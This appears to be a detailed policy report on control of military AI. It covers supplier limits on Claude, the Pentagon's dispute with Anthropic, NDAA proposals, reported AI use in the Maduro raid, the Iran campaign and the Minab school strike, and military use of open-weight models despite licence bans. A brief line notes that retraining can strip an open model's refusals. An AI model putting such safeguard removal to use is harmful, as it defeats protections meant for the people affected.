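The Trump administration holds that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the country fights. It said in its June memorandum that public trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Wei and Shu (2026) make a more theoretical case for government control in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over how it uses AI in military decisions, including which model version it runs, what the system refuses, what records it keeps and who gives final approval. A supplier can weaken that control unintentionally, for instance through a routine update. On their account, an officer who approves every strike may still lack real authority if the supplier's refusals determine which options the officer sees.

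Critics can answer that voters also elected Congress, which has not yet decided the matter. The Pentagon wrote the directive for itself, and one official can waive the review. The contracts are mostly secret, and Rosen observes that OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards "behind closed doors, and without congressional oversight". Defenders of the administration's position can reply that Congress may overrule the directive at any time and that officials answer to the courts and the President, whereas a company's chief executive answers to none of them on military policy. That is a good reason to deny a company any say over particular operations, but a weaker reason to object when a company declines to sell its product for a certain use, since the government keeps all its powers and can buy elsewhere.

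Amodei thinks a supplier may set conditions on a product it knows to be unreliable, and he considers Claude unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Internet Governance Project supports a larger role for companies because they know their own systems best and are often the first to notice the risks. Alexander relies on freedom of contract. He argues that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms when it signed, and that it should not sign contracts containing restrictions it doesn't want.

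An army may come to depend on one supplier and then find it hard to switch, even if it is formally free to. Alexander accepts that Claude was the only leading model properly integrated into classified systems, but says the Pentagon should put up with the "minor annoyance" of connecting another. He probably understated the difficulty, given how slowly the Pentagon moved to replace Claude. Yet by May 2026 it had agreements with several other developers, so the dependence was temporary. Having several suppliers also weakens Amodei's position in practice, because a competitor can offer looser terms than a company that holds to its conditions. The Internet Governance Project therefore wants laws that reward companies for keeping their standards and protect them from retaliation.

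Rosen thinks the companies and the Pentagon both need legislation. Rosen says contracts "are not a substitute for governance frameworks", and the directive is policy rather than statute. Rosen is also concerned about software that suggests targets without firing at them. Armed forces have used it in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm to civilians.

Legislation may be too slow and too rigid. Rosen says that updating a Pentagon directive takes too long to keep up with the technology, and passing a statute usually takes longer. The Pentagon also argues that nobody can predict future combat, so a fixed rule might forbid something that would save lives. Supporters of legislation can reply that a statute could impose duties that stay useful as the technology changes, such as recording why a system chose a target or reporting every waiver to Congress,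 without specifying how much human control each weapon requires. A statute would also apply equally to every supplier's customers and would outlast the current defense secretary.

### Proposals and their status in December 2026

The most advanced proposal is in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the directive's human-judgement standard and its review process into law.

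It would also define the standard in more detail, requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record its target-selection data and logic. Congress could adopt a stricter rule than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch. If the final law required operators to be able to intervene throughout an attack, it might rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its radio link.

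The draft would create a register of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would leave it poorly equipped for this work.

The draft would not enact Anthropic's limits. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the attack on the missile launchers could remain lawful. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other bills Democratic senators have proposed.

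Most of its wording comes from a bill that the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June, and some comes from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go further on nuclear weapons by also banning AI from targeting them. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin have introduced their own bills. None of these bills appears to have become law.

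By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's bill had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A November spending summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the Senate's own bill, S. 4784. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final text by early December, so the AI provisions could still change or disappear.

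The Pentagon is preparing for a larger role for autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, and the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans to choose a commander by 7 January and begin operations by October 2027. The new command needs legislation, but the memo, dated 30 November, says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

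CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted this definition in its overdue update, a language model inside the Maven Smart System might come under the directive's testing and legal reviews for the first time. The Pentagon has not publicly committed to the idea.

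Other proposals would make a supplier's limits matter less. Wei and Shu describe a design in which commercial models are interchangeable parts and the state owns the software around them. An officer's request would go first to the state's software, which would choose a model, convert the answer into a standard format, apply the government's own restrictions and log every step. If Claude refused the request or its supplier withdrew, the software could send the request to another model. Only an authorised person could turn the answer into an action. The design is conceptual, and Wei and Shu keep its internal methods secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would work. President Trump's memorandum is meant to give agencies similar independence. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the newest models from several vendors.

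An army that could switch models this easily would have less reason to punish a supplier for refusing. The refusal would also protect nobody if another model carried out the same request. A limit would remain effective only if every capable supplier kept it, or if the government wrote it into its own software.

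## Reported use of commercial models in military operations

Armed forces seldom confirm which software they used in an attack. The US military did so in February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's machine-learning software had used computer vision to help identify the targets. According to Airwars, which investigates civilian harm from military action, this was the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. No US official appears to have been as specific about the use of a language model such as Claude.

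Most reports about Claude rely on anonymous officials. When other newspapers repeat one newspaper's sources, they add no evidence. Even a well-sourced report usually shows only that the people running an operation had access to a model. To show that the model changed a decision, a reporter would need its answers and a record of what officers did with them. Showing a breach of policy would also require the customer's contract.

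### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people were killed, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. The Greek news outlet To Vima (2026) also carried the article. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment, and Anthropic said it could not discuss any specific operation.

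Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, has come closest to confirming the story on the record. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, he recalled hearing that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid. He had worried that the software might fail or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one". The remark makes little sense unless Claude had some part in the raid, but he did not say what that part was.

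The Journal said it was unclear exactly how the military had used Claude, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Claude could have summarised intelligence reports weeks before the raid, which would belong to the "find" step of the kill chain, or helped follow Maduro's movements on the night. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and gives Maduro as an example. That suggests finding, fixing or tracking, but Semafor was writing about AI in general, not Claude.

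Some retellings claimed more than the Journal reported. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a short summary of the Journal's article, states that the mission reportedly included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. To Vima's article reports that US forces used Claude and that they bombed Caracas, but does not connect the two.

Several outlets noted that Anthropic's guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence or conduct surveillance. But Anthropic had already loosened those rules for Pentagon users, so a use that conflicts with the public guidelines did not necessarily break the Pentagon's terms. The two limits Anthropic still insisted on, covering surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, do not seem to apply either, since Maduro was not an American and no report suggests that a weapon chose its own target.

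An Anthropic spokesman said the company works closely with its partners to ensure compliance. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude, so any such assurance must depend largely on what those partners report. Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's use. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked whether Claude was used, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". If the executive did ask, the question is evidence of how little Anthropic could see, because it would not have needed to ask if it could read the logs.

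### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported that, according to CBS News sources, the military used Claude in the campaign. The Washington Post's sources said that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and remained central to the campaign, according to Capital Brief. Claude's use is fairly well supported, since two newsrooms cited their own sources. The President's order allowed six months to phase Claude out, although headlines such as Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* gave the impression that the Pentagon was defying the ban.

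Reporters have described Maven's work in more detail than Claude's. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified the most important targets in Iran and helped choose weapons for them. That places Maven in the "find" and "target" steps. Futurism relays that the New York Times' sources described a narrower role for Claude, which was to work with Maven to "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". This is part of the "find" step.

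Maven includes other software besides Claude. Its computer vision was helping to identify targets by February 2024, months before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership. Claude could produce a list of targets in Maven after reading thousands of intelligence reports, or an older program could score each site and Claude could simply turn the scores into a readable paragraph. Either would be consistent with the statement that Claude is "in" Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", but this may credit Claude with the whole platform's output.

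Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar denied that AI picks the targets, but four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and other staff may review the strikes afterwards, so the figure does not measure how long anyone looks at a target. If it is roughly right, though, the planner cannot be examining each strike in any depth.

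Few people outside the military have tried to measure the effects of such software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced the software, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The timing alone does not prove that Maven caused the increase, and the study is about an earlier technology than language models.

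### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Earlier reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the death toll at 175 or more.

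Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. Two told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found a "targeting error", in which US forces used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency and mistook the school for part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it, but the warning never reached the people who needed it, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

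Sources involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven contributed to the error. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes.

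Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. The naval base was probably on a list of fixed targets that the United States had built up over decades, and reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Both accounts can be true, since Maven may have recommended a site that was already on the list and officers may then have approved it without a proper check. That would be a human error, but the software would have made it more likely by reducing hours of work on the target list to minutes. However, software that searched analysts' old notes might have found the 2019 warning. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a brief news report in The Yeshiva World.

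None of these accounts connects Claude to the choice of the school. The New York Times reported that investigators were examining whether any AI model was at fault. Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had a role, and more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final official account. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth when the findings would be released, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October.

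Even if Claude helped put the school on the target list, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have covered it. One would not have applied because the target was foreign. The other addresses weapons that act without a person's approval, but in all the available accounts of Minab, people approved the strike, reportedly on the basis of a bad recommendation.

### Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services

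Israel's armed forces obtained commercial AI largely as a cloud customer of Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, based on internal Microsoft data, that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI services by March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. These figures don't show what the military used the services for.

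The agency relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for its account of what the military used the technology for. One said that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which officers could then search and compare with Israel's own targeting systems. This would serve the "find" and "fix" steps. An officer also described an error that could have affected who became a target. A machine translation confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip on a grenade launcher, and the people checking it did not notice at first. This is unusually specific evidence of how a model's output can enter a targeting file, although the account did not link the mistake to a particular company's model.

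OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That is consistent with the records, because a customer can use OpenAI's models through Azure without a contract with OpenAI. Any enforcement of usage policies then depends largely on Microsoft. In May 2025, Microsoft said internal and external reviews had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

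In a second investigation, published on 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. In response, Microsoft ordered another review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

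Microsoft cut off some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. Smith said Microsoft ended the subscriptions because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company did not say that the air strikes had broken its terms or claim to have established whether its services had contributed to them.

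Microsoft could act because it ran the servers, whereas Anthropic did not run the Pentagon's. Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the Guardian's report. But the unit had been using the system since 2022, according to the Guardian, and Microsoft's first review had not ended that use. Microsoft had also promised its customers privacy, so its reviewers examined the company's own business records and did not read the ministry's data. This kind of promise protects ordinary customers but also makes violations of usage policies harder to detect.

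The cut-off did not necessarily end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and that the newspaper's sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. A supplier that can cut off access can therefore end its own part in a forbidden use, but a customer with warning and an alternative can continue elsewhere.

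The table grades the evidence for each case.

| Case | Step of the kill chain | Best evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro raid, January 2026 | Not established; perhaps find, fix or track | Anonymous sources; an indirect remark by a named official | What Claude did and whether it mattered |
| Claude in Maven during the Iran campaign | Find | Anonymous sources for Claude's task; named officials for its presence in Maven | Which of Maven's recommendations came from Claude |
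| Minab school, February 2026 | Target, through Maven | Anonymous people involved in the review | Whether Claude had any part |
| Israeli intelligence | Find and fix | Company records and a company statement; anonymous officers for the purpose | Which strikes drew on the services |

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon took far longer to stop using Claude than Microsoft took to disable Unit 8200's services. The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026), and Palantir could not simply delete it. Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported that two weeks after the President's order, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products were still "integrated with Anthropic".

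Parts of the military moved away from Anthropic's products at different speeds. Colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Air Force's research laboratory sent its contractors a memo telling them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and the Taiwanese site TechNews described it in July.

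The Pentagon as a whole missed its early September deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that all the work on Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier.

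Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he was a party to the dispute and had reason to make the replacement look easy. The BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts may be partly right, since Maven's users could have moved to other models while Claude remained installed on some networks. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's use of the word "all", and outsiders cannot settle the question without the system's records. According to Stan's paraphrase, Sankar said on CBS on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude "with no operational impact".

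Outsiders cannot check that claim either. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another US official, whom Vincent does not name, said that Claude at home took 20 minutes to do work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's general AI portal, such as the lack of agents, so the comparison is mostly between ways of working rather than models. Nobody has published a test of how accurately the replacements do Maven's work.

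The Pentagon depended on Claude so much that it kept using the model in a war for months after calling its supplier, Anthropic, a security risk. Removing it at once would have disrupted work in progress. Michael has since said it was a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

Anthropic could not switch Claude off for the Pentagon, and it did not want to leave troops without it. Amodei said in March that the company's priority was to avoid depriving them of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", according to Fortune (2026). A developer with this priority will find it hard to penalize an army by withdrawing a model, since the army depends on the model most when losing it suddenly would be most dangerous.

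*Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir still works with Anthropic while supplying the Pentagon with a platform that runs other companies' models. Sankar, Palantir's CTO, said that people building applications on the platform now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If a company withdrew its hosted model, users could switch to another much faster than they replaced Claude.

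## Open-weight models in military projects

When an army downloads an open-weight model, the developer's rules apply only as licence terms, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove its trained refusals. Military bodies or their contractors in the United States and China have built on such models, and researchers report the same of Russia. Some of these uses violated the licence.

### What a licence needs in order to work

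The developer's licence lets anyone copy and run the weights, except for certain uses. If someone uses them for an excluded purpose, the developer can sue for copyright infringement, or for breach of contract if the user agreed to the terms.

Both claims are weaker for a model than for ordinary software. Copyright requires a human author, and a training run produces the weights automatically. No court has settled the question, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers protection unlikely. A contract requires agreement, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Google and Meta both state that anyone who uses their models accepts the terms. But people repeatedly modify and repost open models, and the notices can get lost, so later users may never have seen a ban on military use.

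Even if the licence binds the user, the developer cannot enforce it without learning of the breach, and it receives no logs from a downloaded model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives an email address for reporting violations. Meta therefore relies on informants, journalists and users who publish what they have done.

The developer then needs a defendant against which a court can enforce the terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover most of its open Gemma models, send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. Those courts could hold a Californian start-up to the terms, but a foreign army would probably claim immunity as part of a state, and it may own nothing in California that a court could seize.

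Even if Google won a court judgment for breach of its terms, the ruling might have little practical effect. The terms require users to delete every copy of the model once Google ends their rights, but Google could not check this inside a military network. Damages would be hard to calculate because Google gives the model away. Google also reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot remotely restrict a model on a computer that never connects to Google.

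Licences work best on companies that would be harmed by breaching them. A US defence contractor has assets and lawyers, does other business with the developer, and would not want to explain a breach to the Pentagon.

*Current Model Cards* accepts that lawsuits are often impractical and suggests other kinds of pressure. Developers could make people acknowledge the restrictions before downloading, and hosting sites could remove models with a documented record of misuse. These measures might discourage a careless start-up, but they would not affect an army that keeps its modified version on its own network, where the hosting site cannot remove it.

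### The military clauses compared

Meta and DeepSeek both restrict military use, although the comparison in *Current Model Cards* lists a restriction only for DeepSeek. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow its use policy, which forbids "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The clause appears under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover an army's payroll. That argument wouldn't work for DeepSeek's licence (DeepSeek, 2023), which forbids "military use in any way" of the model and anything derived from it, including a new model trained on its answers.

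Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on armed forces. It forbids tracking people without their consent and generating content that facilitates violence. Those rules might cover a targeting tool but are unlikely to cover a program that plans fuel deliveries.

Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models says it covers open-source models, and it forbids users to create weapons. Neither the policy nor *Model Governance*, the company's summary of its rules, has a clause on armed forces. Alibaba threatens violators with warnings, account limits and legal action, but account limits don't stop anyone from running a downloaded copy.

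Qwen's policy also has a legal weakness. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use the work for any purpose. *Current Model Cards* argues that a separate document cannot restrict such a grant, and notes that Qwen's documentation does not refer to the policy. An arms maker that used Qwen to design a warhead could say that the licence allowed this and that it had never agreed to any other terms.

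| Model | Military use | Weapons | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Banned, along with warfare and espionage | Guns and "illegal weapons" banned, including weapon development | Policy within Meta's own licence |
| Gemma before version 4 | No clause | No clause; ban on content that facilitates violence | Policy within Google's own terms |
| Gemma 4 | No restriction in the licence | No restriction in the licence | Apache 2.0 |
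| DeepSeek V2 and V3 | Banned "in any way" | Falls under the military ban | DeepSeek's own licence |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No restriction in the licence | No restriction in the licence | MIT |
| Qwen | No clause | Creating weapons banned | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a separate policy |

DeepSeek and Google have both dropped restrictions in newer releases. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum noted in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek had attached its own licence to V2 and V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use the work "without restriction". Google announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0 in *Gemma 4* (2026), saying it wanted to spare developers "restrictive barriers".

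These releases are typical of open models. In January 2026, 61 per cent of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had permissive licences, according to *Current Model Cards*. Only 21 per cent came with a use policy. A military user who wants to comply with the licence can therefore usually find a capable model whose terms permit the work.

### Llama in China and the United States

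Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* already banned military use. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a paper about a military chatbot built on Llama 2. The paper became widely known on 1 November through the Reuters investigation *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

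The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. They intended it to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this.

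The paper is good evidence that the experiment took place, because the people who ran it described it themselves. It does not show that any unit used ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the large-scale training and adapting a finished model takes far less data.

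Pomfret and Pang found other Chinese papers. Two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta does not appear to have sued anyone. It learned of the breach only because the researchers publicly named Llama, and it had no practical way to reach them or recover the model. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, calls enforcement of Meta's ban "a challenge".

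Three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. The timing suggests a response to the report, though the post does not mention ChatBIT. Meta must have begun the arrangements earlier, because it named 14 partner companies and described work already under way.

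Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin used it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, and sold the result as Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 described in *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Scale AI's use is the closest of the three to the kill chain. It also resembles what the Chinese researchers hoped ChatBIT would eventually do, so Meta's permission depends more on who the user is than on what the model does.

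Meta later extended this access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that the company was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. He gave one example from the US Army, a pilot project to speed up routine repairs. The American evidence consists of company announcements, which describe products and trials but no use in combat.

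The Llama 4 policy still bans military use and contains no exception for any government, so these permissions must come from separate terms. Ukraine is not on Kaplan's list, so a Ukrainian brigade that used Llama to sort reconnaissance reports without separate permission would breach the policy, as the PLA's researchers did. The policy also bars companies based in the European Union from using Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A French defence contractor would seemingly need Meta to waive both rules to build on one of these models.

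### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military use

By 2025 Chinese military offices were asking for Chinese models by name. That October, Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these requests are a tiny share of its published purchases, though secret projects would not appear there.

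*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the most detailed examples. It draws on an analysis of thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a system with a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a command-and-control system for groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could link to DeepSeek for "intelligent attack", and another document concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

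In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, to run "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B". The laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, or something similar. The DeepSeek model is probably the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. According to *Current Model Cards*, such versions remain subject to the original model's terms. If so, the laboratory would breach Meta's ban on military use by running the model, perhaps without knowing it, since the model carries DeepSeek's name.

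A tender shows that an office wanted a system and was prepared to pay for it, but the supplier may not have delivered it, or the unit may not have used it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Yet they also write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", a stronger claim than most of their examples support.

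Cheung and Lau report that private firms have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and that some pilot projects are under way. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, has said publicly that his team uses DeepSeek in its research. The state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres per hour and was, according to Reuters, "powered by DeepSeek". A large language model would be a strange choice for steering at that speed, so DeepSeek may handle orders or planning instead. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. None of these sources confirms that a unit has used DeepSeek or Qwen in combat.

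Claims about performance need even more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The human figure works out to about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for a careful assessment. Reuters could not verify the claim.

PLA researchers are divided over DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite military academics who think R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles and found that V3 sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others complain that tests were small and response times uneven.

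Most of this use may not break any licence. Many tenders ask only for "DeepSeek", and a supplier can choose R1, whose licence allows any use. If the supplier installed V3 under the 2023 licence, only DeepSeek could object, and it would have to sue its own country's army under Chinese law in a court in Hangzhou, its home city. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. Reuters quotes no evidence for this, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. If the statement is true, DeepSeek has in effect waived its ban on military use.

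### Russian software built on foreign models

Russia has not released a model that rivals these, and its government does not expect to. Its national AI strategy acknowledges limited access to advanced computing and aims to apply what others have developed. In April 2026 CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that Russian developers adapt Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek into applications for government and military use.

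CSIS worked only from open sources. It read Russian policy documents and official statements, followed more than 150 Telegram channels, some of them semi-closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists. Such sources are good for learning what Russian developers are building and which models they prefer. They are weaker evidence that a particular model runs in a system at the front, since soldiers who face a weapon or capture its remains rarely learn which language model helped a Russian staff officer write the order. (The chips and vision software found in Russian drones are separate and much firmer evidence, but of a different technology.)

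Three of the four developers have objected in writing to military use. Meta's policy and DeepSeek's licence for V2 and V3 forbid it. Mistral's usage policy lists "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. None of the three could realistically enforce its rules against the Russian defence ministry.

President Putin has called for "protected" Russian AI in automated command systems, but the Russian army builds on American, French and Chinese models. Running these models on Russian computers removes the risk that a foreign supplier will cut off access, but it does not guarantee that they are free of hidden flaws or the original developer's biases.

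### The case for open weights in defence, and the replies

Open-weight models appeal to US allies mainly because they offer independence from suppliers. Kaplan points out that governments can run Llama without sending sensitive data to another company, train it further on secret material and install it on networks at different levels of classification. The Pentagon's trouble in replacing Claude gives every army a reason to want this independence, and allies have another reason because their American suppliers also answer to the US government.

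However, this independence covers only the version an ally already has. Meta decides which countries may use its models for military purposes "in consultation with the US government", and it could stop publishing new ones. The ally's model would then still work but fall further behind each year.

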